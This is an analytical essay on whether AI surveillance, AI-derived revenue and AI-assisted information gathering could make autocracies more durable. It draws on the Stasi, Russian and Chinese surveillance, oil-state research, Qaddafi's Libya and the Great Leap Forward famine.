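The Stasi was very good at finding organisers. In June 1989 it counted roughly 2,500 people in East Germany's opposition groups, with about 60 in their hard core. Its informers included Wolfgang Schnur and Ibrahim Böhme, who later led two of the new opposition parties. On 31 August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked his commanders whether the country was about to see another uprising like that of 17 June 1953, which Soviet tanks had crushed. But less than three months later the Berlin Wall was open, and in January 1990 protesters occupied the Stasi's headquarters.

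The Stasi had good information on 2,500 activists, but not on the hundreds of thousands of people who were marching by October 1989 and had never belonged to an opposition group. Many of them had probably disliked the regime for years and hidden it. They came out once Hungary had opened its border, tens of thousands of East Germans had left through it, and the first marchers had got home safely.

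Surveillance may have helped the East German regime last forty years, with no uprising after 1953, though the Soviet army deserves much of the credit. Communist governments in Poland and Hungary, which watched their people less closely, lost power at about the same time. The withdrawal of Soviet support explains all these collapses better than anything the secret police did. East Germany shows that even extremely dense surveillance cannot save a regime that has lost its foreign protector and is unsure whether to shoot protesters.

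AI might have helped the Stasi most once the crowds had formed. Suppose the police can arrest 1,000 people in a night. In a crowd of 2,000, each person has a 50% chance of arrest, but in a crowd of 70,000, the size of the march in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the chance is about 1.4%. A crowd protects its members partly because the police cannot arrest everybody on the spot, and at the time they had no quick way to identify the rest. With facial recognition, they can identify most of the marchers afterwards and arrest them over the following months. A person deciding whether to join then has to consider whether the regime will last long enough to arrest them.

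### Cameras in Russia, Iran and Africa

Russian police already use video analysis to arrest protesters. In January 2021 they arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his home the day after a protest rally. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* describes his arrest as part of the first such case in Russia. By 2023 Moscow had connected more than 220,000 video devices to a single data centre.

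The offences have since become much smaller. In June 2026 a court sentenced a 15-year-old girl from Stavropol Krai to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny", the name of the dead opposition leader, on a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism officers were monitoring. A pensioner in Astrakhan, whom the police identified from surveillance footage, received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Few police forces would assign detectives to such a minor case, but they might pursue it if cameras greatly reduced the work involved.

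Iran buys much of its surveillance equipment abroad. In February 2026 the free-speech organisation Article 19 found that Iran relied heavily on Chinese companies for facial recognition and internet filtering. Journalists at Le Monde and Forbidden Stories found that Iran had also acquired FindFace, a Russian facial-recognition system. Iran uses street cameras to look for women who break the dress code, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, women kept breaking it.

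Eleven African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including more than $470 million by Nigeria, according to a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network. The researchers found little evidence that the cameras reduced crime, and found them clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise. In an opinion piece for Global Voices that discusses the study, Khalid Bencherif argues that many protests now never form because the organisers know that the police have seen them. That is plausible, but he has no count of protests that never formed, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

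Feldstein and Joshi expect AI surveillance systems to keep spreading because the cost of running advanced AI models is falling quickly enough for poorer states to afford them. China's police may have indirectly helped surveillance technology spread abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that facial-recognition companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest.

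In the Russian cases, the police needed to identify someone who had already acted. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this, but they think it is far worse at searching millions of ordinary people for the few who might become a threat. A regime would need to do that to stop a protest before anyone had planned it.

### The calibration dilemma

A system for identifying future opponents gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high that score must be before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A lower threshold flags more innocent people (false positives), while a higher one misses more real opponents (false negatives).

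They argue that better AI cannot remove the dilemma, mainly because real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. Suppose this means that it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else. It will then flag nine or ten threats, along with about 10,000 other people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat, and the police have no way of knowing which one.

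During the pandemic, China's health code app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could decide whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. The authorities set a low threshold for flagging people because one missed infection could start an outbreak. Some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In October 2022 a protester hung banners attacking the "dictator" from Beijing's Sitong Bridge, and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions, and the police detained or pressured some of the protesters.

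This is a good example of the threshold whiplash they predict. The reversal came in winter, when many elderly people had not had a booster, and the wave of infections that followed killed a great many of them. The episode is weaker evidence about false positives. A lockdown confined everyone in a building or district, whatever their own codes. The immediate trigger for the November protests was a deadly fire in an Ürümqi apartment block, where many people believed that lockdown barriers had hampered the rescue. The Omicron variant was also spreading too fast for the old policy to work, so the government might well have had to abandon zero-COVID even if its app had never made a mistake.

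The protests show that surveillance can fail when a policy angers almost everybody at once. They grew despite heavy online censorship, and they were not the work of a few organisers whom the police could have arrested in advance.

### A second check

Anastasopoulos and Lian write, "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." This is true of a single check of fixed accuracy, but police forces rarely have to rely on just one. They could run a second check on the people the first one flagged.

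If the second check is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it clears 99% of the 10,000 innocent people and leaves about 100 flagged. It also wrongly clears about 1% of the real threats.

| Independent checks | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Real threats as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
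| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

A threat is 99 times as likely as an innocent person to fail each check, so each failed check multiplies the odds that the person is a threat by 99. The odds start at about one to 100,000, so a person must fail three checks before they are more likely to be a threat than innocent. The second check can cost much more per person than the first, because it covers 10,000 people instead of a million. A single check that was 99.99% accurate would have about the same effect as two that were 99% accurate.

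So better AI could make the calibration dilemma much less severe. Whether it would depends mainly on whether the two checks make independent errors. If 5% of the first check's false alarms involve people whom the second check is bound to misjudge too, about 600 innocent people remain flagged instead of 100. If the share is 20%, about 2,100 remain.

When the police want to know who was at a particular place, it is realistic to assume that camera and phone errors are independent, because they have different causes. A camera may mistake a stranger for a man who looks like him, but that man's phone is unlikely to have been there at the same time. Checking the phone therefore removes most of the camera's errors.

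Expecting a second system to correct the first one's mistakes is much less realistic when the police want to know what somebody intends to do. A labour lawyer may meet strikers, use encrypted messages and travel to towns with recent unrest, all for her job. A second system that looks at her bank records and friends will probably find her suspicious too, because she does live much like an organiser. Some people who will join a protest next month have not yet decided to, so no check can detect their intention now.

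Human reviewers may not be independent either. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including the Russian surveillance system Sfera and China's predictive policing platform in Xinjiang. They found that weak compliance by the people operating such systems can nullify human oversight. An officer in an autocracy has a further reason to confirm the threats a system flags. If he clears somebody who later leads a protest, his superiors will want to know why, but they will probably never ask about an innocent person he confirmed as a threat. A regime could hide the system's assessment from him and punish both kinds of mistake, but it would first have to find out who was innocent. That is hard where frightened citizens and officials distort the information that reaches the top.

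Requiring two checks to agree also helps careful opponents, who need to fool only one of them. If each check catches 60% of the people who take precautions, both together catch 36%, so more than six of the ten threats would escape. The regime could act on either alarm, but that would bring back the false positives. Better technology could make both kinds of error far smaller, but no improvement would remove this part of the calibration dilemma.

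### How much error a regime can tolerate

A hundred false alarms might overwhelm some regimes but not others. In Xu's data, the average Chinese county has about 500,000 residents. If threats were as rare there as in the example, the county would contain five of them. A single check would leave its police with 5,000 innocent people to investigate, which is far too many, but two independent checks would leave 50. A county force could watch 50 people more or less indefinitely without most of them ever knowing.

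False alarms also weaken deterrence less than the low share of real threats among flagged people suggests. Even with a single check, someone who organises a protest has a 99% chance of being flagged, and someone who stays quiet has a 1% chance. Nearly everyone the police investigate is innocent, yet staying quiet is by far the safer choice. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that people learn from false positives that obedience will not protect them, but that would be true of a much less accurate system. If a system flagged 30% of organisers and 20% of everybody else, obeying would make a person little safer.

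How much a surveillance system's errors harm the regime depends largely on what happens to the people it flags. Taking an extra look at their messages does the regime almost no harm if they never find out, but imprisoning them angers their relatives. Even then, a regime can tolerate a great many errors if the victims have little power and the rest of the country does not sympathise with them. In one week of June 2017, the Xinjiang platform flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal charges. Hardly any of these people can have been planning violence. The campaign continued for years and did not visibly weaken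 the party's hold on the region. By contrast, the party ended zero-COVID within weeks of the protests in China's largest cities.

A regime can therefore set a low threshold for a minority it distrusts and a high one for the capital's middle class. Sania and colleagues found that some systems record traits that identify members of vulnerable groups, which would make this easy.

The other kind of error, missing a real threat, is usually less dangerous when the threat comes from the public than from insiders. An uprising needs many people, so a regime can miss several organisers if it catches enough of the others to keep them from linking up, whereas a single general it misses may be able to carry out a coup.

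In the longer term, surveillance might create some of the anger it suppresses. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that people who know the state is watching them lose trust in it, and cite research in which lower trust goes with more protest. Xu found that local governments with better surveillance spent less on the services that kept moderates content, which may be another source of anger. A regime could then have fewer small protests but a greater risk of a very large one, as East Germany did. The studies of digital repression cover too few years to test this. Beraja and colleagues cover seven years and Frantz and colleagues seventeen, while East Germany went 36 years between its two uprisings.

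## Revenue that does not depend on taxpayers

Surveillance may keep people quiet, but the government still depends on their work. Most states raise most of their revenue by taxing what people earn and buy, so even a dictator loses money when workers strike, emigrate or never learn to read. If AI did most of the work, he could tax the companies that owned the AI, or own it himself, and he would hardly need his people's labour.

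### How AI could replace taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments look after their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Workers have received around 60% of US national output for over a century. If AI took over their work, that income would go to whoever owned the AI. Governments would come to rely on those owners for revenue, and would have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them.

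Olson's stationary bandit shows how a ruler's incentive to educate people would change. Suppose he takes half of what his village produces, and a school that costs $1 million will raise its pupils' lifetime output by $3 million. He gets back $1.5 million, so he builds it. If AI can do most of the jobs the pupils would have had, the school might raise their output by only $1 million. He would then get back $500,000, so he wouldn't build it. The village may be far richer by then, but he no longer has a financial reason to educate anyone in it.

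Strikes would also become less effective. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending cannot survive a long general strike, but one that gets 20% probably can.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil rather than to earlier machines such as the steam engine. Advanced AI is extremely expensive to develop, a few companies and states control it, and it can earn a fortune while employing few people. A country that lives mainly on such income, and needs little tax from its people, is called a rentier state. The essay's title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with valuable natural resources to stay poor or autocratic.

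How soon any of this might happen is very uncertain. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a similar outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but very damaging. Ordinary people might even gain influence for a while, because workers who could still do what machines could not would be scarce, and a ruler would have to keep them happy. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

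No government yet depends on income from AI, so the best evidence comes from oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine compare Norway, which grew rich on its oil, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has stayed poor despite its minerals. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways. The same is true of almost any two countries, so political scientists have turned to comparisons of many countries.

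### Oil and the survival of regimes

Oil revenue could protect an autocrat by letting him keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how he spends the money. He can also use it to hand out jobs and contracts, or to pay for a bigger army. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

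But oil states might be autocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when it struck oil in 1938. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tried to account for this by comparing each country with itself over time, using data that went back as far as 1800. Of the 53 countries it examined that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests across countries found no resource curse either.

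*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reaches a different conclusion from the same data. Most of the 53 countries did become more democratic, but countries without oil became much more so. The gains in the 53 countries are therefore not evidence that oil is harmless to democracy.

Andersen and Ross also argue that two centuries of data hide a change in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the oilfields or negotiated better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil helps autocrats by giving them money, it should have helped them much more afterward. The yearly rates at which countries became democratic fit that prediction.

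| Oil income per person | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, 1940–1980 | Yearly chance, 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Under $500 | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

A dictatorship with a 3.51% chance of becoming democratic each year has a 54% chance of doing so within 22 years, compared with 15% for one with a 0.74% chance each year.

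The table does not account for geography, and many of the countries that became democratic after 1980 were in Latin America and eastern Europe, where there were few major oil producers. Andersen and Ross still found that oil held back democracy in the later period when they ran regressions controlling for democracy in the surrounding region and fixed differences between countries. The size of the effect depends heavily on the year they assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by one point over five years if they choose 1980, but by 4.7 points if they choose 1984. They admit they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change.

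All these studies measure democracy, but an autocracy can also end when another autocracy replaces it. *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) studied the two endings separately in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007. In an average year, a little over 2% of autocracies ended in each way.

Wright and colleagues found that countries with more oil on average became democratic less often. But when a country's oil income rose, its chance of becoming democratic did not measurably change, even after 1979. Instead, a rival group became less likely to overthrow the regime and set up its own dictatorship. Their main estimate is that doubling oil income reduces the odds of such a takeover by about a fifth, although the data are consistent with anything from 5% to 35%. Military spending also rose with oil income, so rulers may have used the money to keep their officers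 loyal.

Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, worry that with AI, rulers will neglect people they do not need to tax. The changes within countries suggest that oil protects a regime mainly by paying for defence against armed rivals, which any other large source of money could do just as well. The comparison between countries fits their argument better, but history and geography are more likely to distort it.

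According to *Curving the Resource Curse* (2020), researchers increasingly agree that oil-rich autocrats often face violent challenges, though they seem to suppress other kinds of pressure easily. Large oil revenues give rivals more reason to fight for control of the state.

### Oil and war

The best-known research on how oil affects a ruler's decisions concerns international conflict. In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, Colgan (2010) studied militarized disputes between states, which range from threats and shows of force to full wars. He defines a petrostate as a country whose revenue from net oil exports equals at least 10% of its national output. His later book, *Petro-Aggression*, reports that petrostates on average get into such disputes at a rate more than 50% higher than other countries. *Why Are Oil Producing States Prone To War?*, Levi's summary of the 2010 article, reports that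 they are also 94% more likely to start one.

These averages hide a large difference between governments. Some are revolutionary, meaning they overthrew the old order and set out to remake the country. Among countries without much oil, revolutionary governments are about 50% more likely than others to start a dispute, according to *Petro-Aggression*. Among petrostates, they are about 250% more likely, or three and a half times as likely.

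Colgan argues that oil gives leaders freedom, and that revolutionary leaders are more inclined to use that freedom for aggression. Oil money pays for weapons and buys off people who might otherwise punish a leader for a failed war. But it also gives him a reason to avoid war, since fighting can stop the exports he relies on. Whether a petrostate becomes aggressive therefore depends largely on what its leader wants.

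This fits the earlier calculation, in which a secure ruler gambled only for a large prize. A successful war is worth a great deal to a revolutionary who wants to unite the region under his leadership, but little to a king who mainly wants to keep his throne and his palaces.

Hagerdal (2021) points out that Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have oil and autocratic rulers but have started few disputes. He also notes that they have been staunch allies of the United States, so American protection might explain some of their caution. But Saudi Arabia and the Emirates went to war in Yemen in 2015 without a revolution at home, and Colgan's data, which end in 2001, don't cover that war.

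Colgan's finding has other weaknesses. Revolutionary governments start more conflicts even without oil, according to a review in New Security Beat, so oil can explain only part of their aggression. Few countries have had both oil and a revolutionary government, and a handful of regimes may account for much of the difference. In the chapter *Does oil cause revolution?* (Colgan 2013), Colgan also acknowledges that the findings could mean something quite different if oil itself makes revolutions more likely.

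If AI revenue had the same effect, most rulers who received it would behave much as before, but the few with grand ambitions would become far more dangerous. Across many countries, that would make rule more erratic.

### Qaddafi's Libya

Libya began exporting oil in 1961 under King Idris, who allowed American and British bases on his territory and started no wars. The oil money did not prevent a coup in September 1969, when junior officers led by the 27-year-old Muammar Qaddafi took power almost without bloodshed while Idris was abroad. Qaddafi forced the oil companies to accept higher prices and then nationalized much of the industry. Libya had only about two million people, so the revenue could pay for housing, free schools and hospitals, as well as more Soviet tanks than the army could crew.

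At first he ruled with a council of 12 officers. In 1975 some of them plotted to remove him, partly because they opposed how he was spending the oil money. The plot failed, and only five of the 12 kept their positions. From then on, few people in the regime could make him change his mind.

In 1973 Libya occupied the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert in northern Chad. Over the following years Qaddafi sent troops much further south and backed one side after another in Chad's civil war. In 1987 Chadian soldiers in Toyota pickup trucks, with French and American support, overran his main bases in the north and raided an airfield inside Libya. Libya lost thousands of men, perhaps as many as 7,500. Qaddafi had denied that his army was in Chad, so he disowned the soldiers the Chadians captured, including the commander Khalifa Haftar, who then joined the opposition. In 1994 the International Court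 of Justice awarded the strip to Chad.

Qaddafi also paid for violence much further away. He shipped weapons to the Irish Republican Army. In 1986 the United States bombed Tripoli and Benghazi after blaming Libya for an attack on a Berlin nightclub. Two years later a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A Scottish court eventually convicted a Libyan intelligence officer of the bombing. A bomb on a French airliner killed another 170 people in 1989. The United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992, and Libya later agreed to pay the Lockerbie families up to $2.7 billion.

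Qaddafi did not lose his position over any of this. The Wilson Center's *Petro Politics*, a report on Colgan's research, cites him and Saddam Hussein as leaders who came to power through revolution and remained aggressive. But oil was not the source of Qaddafi's ambitions. His hero, Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser, had sent tens of thousands of soldiers to fight in Yemen in the 1960s with very little oil to pay for it. Oil let Qaddafi, the ruler of a much smaller country, keep spending on such projects after they had failed.

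Qaddafi became more accommodating when money ran short. Libya's oil revenue fell from more than $20 billion in 1980 to about a quarter of that in 1986. Over the next two years he allowed private shops to reopen and released hundreds of political prisoners. Rentier theory predicts this, although the defeat in Chad and the American bombing may also have made him more careful.

In February 2011 protests began in Benghazi, and army units in the east changed sides within days. The government offered every family 500 dinars, about $400, and promised state employees large pay rises, but the uprising continued. Foreign governments froze tens of billions of dollars of Libyan assets. On 19 March Western aircraft began bombing Qaddafi's forces, which had reached the edge of Benghazi. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Qaddafi in October, 42 years after his coup. Without the bombing he might well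 have recaptured Benghazi and stayed in power. Still, four decades of spending oil money to keep Libyans loyal did not stop a large part of the country from abandoning him in a week.

### How far AI resembles oil

Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to strengthen autocrats once governments rather than foreign companies received the profits. With AI, foreign companies would receive the profits in most autocracies, because these governments would rent it from them and pay for it out of other income. A ruler could tax the local businesses that use AI, but the foreign supplier might raise its prices and take most of their gains.

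A ruler would also find AI harder to nationalize than oil. An oilfield cannot leave the country and may produce for decades. He could seize a data centre, but its chips would be out of date in a few years, and the foreign company that supplied them could refuse to sell him more. China's government would have far less difficulty because it has its own AI industry.

AI income also depends on electricity and skilled staff, but this need not give the public more influence. Many oil states had to hire foreign geologists and engineers, and a ruler can satisfy a few thousand well-paid specialists without giving anything to the rest of the population. The oil-rich Gulf states have plenty of energy and money, so they are better placed than most autocracies to build data centres.

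AI brings in revenue only if someone buys what it produces. Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, which is why sanctions and frozen assets hurt Libya so much. Most businesses that now use AI sell, directly or indirectly, to ordinary people, and Kulveit and colleagues note that household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. If those people lost their wages, a government would have to find foreign customers or give its own citizens money to spend. It could avoid both only if its machines produced nearly everything it wanted, from food to weapons to more machines, and no oil state has come close to that kind of self-sufficiency.

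In that case AI would free a ruler much more than oil has, because oil replaces taxes but not most kinds of work. An oil state still needs nurses, builders and electricians. Qatar and the Emirates come closest to being exceptions, because foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the private-sector work. Their governments can deport these workers if they strike, and they need very little labour from citizens. Both monarchies have survived since independence in 1971, although in Qatar relatives deposed the ruling emir in 1972 and in 1995.

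Those citizens live very well, which does not fit the prediction that rulers will neglect people they do not need. Their small number makes them cheap to please. Elsewhere, the treatment of citizens in oil states varies widely. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money.

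Eibl and Hertog think rulers share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to buy support. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but expect AI to remove the threat, since the regime could spot rebels early and fight them with drones. Xu's findings on surveillance and welfare spending in China are consistent with this, on a smaller scale.

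On the other hand, AI might produce so much that a ruler could buy consent with a tiny share of his income. If national output rose tenfold, a payment that once took 20% of it would take only 2%. Many rulers would surely pay that much for even a small reduction in the risk of revolt. But a ruler who can afford to be more generous may not be unless someone forces him, as was the case with the president of Equatorial Guinea.

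Generous state payments would not give people back the influence they had as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state which distributes the wealth from AI gains economic power over the people who receive it. A worker can reduce the government's revenue by going on strike, but someone who lives on state payments has no work to withhold, and the government can stop his income if he protests.

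## What the ruler gets to know

Even a ruler with his own income has to know whether the harvest has failed and whether his army can win a war. He learns these things from people who fear him and have good reason to tell him what he hopes to hear. AI might let him find out without relying on them. This matters for both predictions, because a misinformed ruler may lose power by misjudging his people or cause a famine by misjudging the harvest.

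### Why a feared ruler is badly informed

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a ruler threatens his subjects, the more careful they are not to displease him, and the less he knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that a ruler has more to fear as his power grows.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, studied the same silence from the subjects' side. He used the term "preference falsification" for expressing a view in public that one does not hold, because of how others might react. The ruler sees more support than he has, and each discontented subject sees everyone else's public loyalty and may think he is almost alone. A regime can look solid until some small event shows people how many others share their anger. In August 1968 tens of thousands of Romanians cheered Ceauşescu in Bucharest's Palace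 Square, and he seems to have expected the same reception there in December 1989.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, ask whether repression really makes a ruler less secure. It hides discontent, but it also gives him a standing security force that he can mobilize at little extra cost. In their model the ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. The public always shows support for a popular ruler. It also shows support for an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that he is popular before anybody has seen the crowd, the chance after a show of support is

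p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The ruler then decides whether to mobilize his forces, which takes resources but guarantees his survival. If he does not, the opposition may challenge him, and the challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular.

As an invented example, suppose the ruler starts with a 30% chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge him if it sees more than a 30% chance that he is unpopular. The table shows what happens after a crowd has cheered him.

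| Repression | Chance that a crowd cheers an unpopular ruler (q) | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilizing, as a share of the value of power | What the ruler does | Chance that he falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 81% | 90% | Nothing, and nobody challenges him | 0% |
| Moderate | 50% | 46% | 70% | Gambles that the cheers are sincere | 54% |
| Severe | 90% | 32% | 20% | Mobilizes | 0% |

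The mild ruler and his opponents can both believe the cheers. The severe ruler ignores them and mobilizes for protection he may not need. The moderate ruler would keep only 30% of the value of power if he mobilized, so he gambles on a 46% chance of keeping all of it. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceauşescu lost such a gamble.

Now suppose an AI system told the moderate ruler, and nobody else, whether he was really popular. He would save his money when he was popular and usually mobilize when he was not. Sometimes he would bluff by not mobilizing when he was unpopular, because the opposition might take his inaction for confidence. With the same numbers, his chance of falling would drop from 54% to about 14%.

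Rulers already have cruder ways of finding out what people think. They run petition offices and commission opinion polls that only officials may read. Some hold elections that the opposition can contest but will probably lose. These elections reveal some discontent, and they discourage challengers when the ruler wins. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how China's central government uses the country's internet as a source of information while preventing people from using it to organize.

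### The Great Leap Forward

Mao's Great Leap is probably the deadliest case of a government acting on false reports. In 1958 the government merged peasants' farms into communes, sent millions of farm workers to build dams and smelt steel, and set grain targets that local officials competed to exceed. In August, on a visit to Xushui county near Beijing, Mao asked local leaders what they would do with all their surplus grain. In September, Huanjiang county in Guangxi claimed to have harvested 65 tonnes of rice from one mu (a fifteenth of a hectare), hundreds of times a normal yield. Officials had dug up ripening rice from many other fields and packed it into one.

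China's government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, which it later revised to 200 million. Planners who believed the country had too much grain sowed about 9% less land with it the next year. The 1959 harvest fell to 170 million tonnes, and the state took about 40% of it, compared with a quarter in 1957. It sold some back to the villages, but it also fed the cities and exported about 4 million tonnes. Estimates of the rural death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

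Mao knew by the spring of 1959 that officials had exaggerated the harvest, and in April he urged them to report honestly. But in February he had endorsed a report from Guangdong that peasants were hiding grain. When everybody lies about the harvest, a true report of hunger looks to the ruler like another lie. Officials searched houses and beat people to find grain that did not exist.

Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had heard peasants' complaints on a tour of Hunan. In July 1959, while the party's leaders were meeting at Lushan, he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticized the exaggeration and haste. Mao had the letter printed for everyone at the meeting, accused Peng of leading an anti-party clique and replaced him as minister. The purge of "right opportunists" that followed reached more than three million people, by a common estimate. Officials who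 had begun to moderate the Leap stopped, and most of the deaths came after Lushan.

Economists disagree about why the state took so much grain from people who were starving. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared report that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years. They argue that this happened because the government set each region's quota in advance from what it expected the region to grow, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the harvest failed.

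An example shows how this could kill more people where there was more food. Suppose the state plans to leave each villager 220 kg of grain and take the rest. It expects one region to grow 400 kg per person and another 250 kg, so it sets quotas of 180 kg and 30 kg per person. Then both harvests come in 20% short, at 320 kg and 200 kg. If the quotas stay the same, villagers in the productive region are left with 140 kg each, and those in the poorer region with 170 kg.

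James Kai-sing Kung and Shuo Chen blame ambition instead. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) compares provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. The alternates took about 3% more of the harvest in excess procurement. Kung and Chen estimate that rank alone explains about 17% of the excess death rate.

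These accounts can both be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If rigid quotas were to blame, an accurate measure of the 1959 harvest would have saved many lives, provided Beijing could have changed the quotas in time. If ambition was to blame, some provincial leaders may have known the harvest was poor and taken the grain anyway. A better measure would then have helped only if Beijing had used it to punish those leaders, but after Lushan it was punishing the people who objected.

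### How AI could inform a ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn dictatorships' attempt to concentrate all information in one place from a weakness into an advantage. A twentieth-century government could not process so much information, but a modern one might.

In 1959 Beijing could check a county's harvest only by sending more officials. Satellites can now measure how crops are growing, and AI can turn the images into a harvest estimate without relying on anybody in the county. Economists have used a similar method to catch governments lying. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compares official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night. It estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a government would report 5.4% when the economy grew by 4%. A ruler could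 use the same method to check the figures his own provinces report.

A language model could also read public complaints directly. These now pass through several layers of officials, each of whom may remove the embarrassing ones. The model could then advise the ruler on what to do, without the risk that it would leave for a rival's better offer, as an able minister might.

Rulers may also find bad news easier to take from software. Mao treated Peng's letter as a bid for power, and Peng was a marshal who ran the armed forces. A machine has no troops, and a ruler can read its criticism alone in his office without losing face.

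Better information could prevent some disasters even if nobody gained any power over the ruler. In the earlier calculation, a secure ruler considered a gamble in which he would gain 10 if it succeeded and lose 2 if it failed. He accepts it if he thinks its chance of success is above one in six. Suppose the true chance is 10%, but his officials have led him to believe it is 40%. He will go ahead, though he would have refused if he had known the odds. AI that corrected his estimate would make him less erratic without making him easier to remove.

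### Beliefs that shape the data

*Spirals of Delusion*, which Farrell and colleagues wrote to rebut Harari, argues that governments rely on feedback to adjust their policies. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties point out failures that the government would rather ignore. An autocrat has silenced most of these people, and machine learning cannot easily replace them because his government decides what the system measures, what goal it pursues and how to read its results. Farrell and colleagues therefore expect the data to reflect his prejudices, with the added authority of a computer.

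Suppose, for example, that a ruler thinks the people of one district are twice as disloyal as those of another, when they are equally loyal. He sends 200 officers to the first and 100 to the second, and the first has twice as many arrests because it has twice as many officers. A system that learns from the arrests will recommend the same division of officers next year. The ruler's mistake can persist indefinitely, and each year's arrests will seem to confirm it.

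Officials can also feed such a system whatever the leadership seems to want. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance. The companies that sell the software have their own reasons to overstate how reliable it is.

Officials can make a measurement misleading without falsifying records, as some did in China's antipoverty campaign. Xi Jinping had presented the campaign as a triumph of big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved poor people from rural homes into city apartments to improve the statistics, and that some of these people had become poor again. Early in the COVID-19 outbreak, officials in Wuhan did not use an online reporting system that China had built after the SARS epidemic of 2003. They kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political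 meetings had ended.

The Wuhan system failed because it relied on people to enter the cases. Software that read hospital records directly might have raised the alarm. More generally, it is much easier to fake a loyal opinion than a wheat field seen from space. The argument that AI will keep rulers better informed is therefore stronger for harvests and troop movements than for what people think.

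Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" while introducing an experiment that tested a closely related idea.

### Yang's censorship experiment

The political scientist Eddie Yang studied whether repression damages the data that AI learns from. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive subjects or write about them in coded language, so their posts give an AI system few examples of real dissent to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

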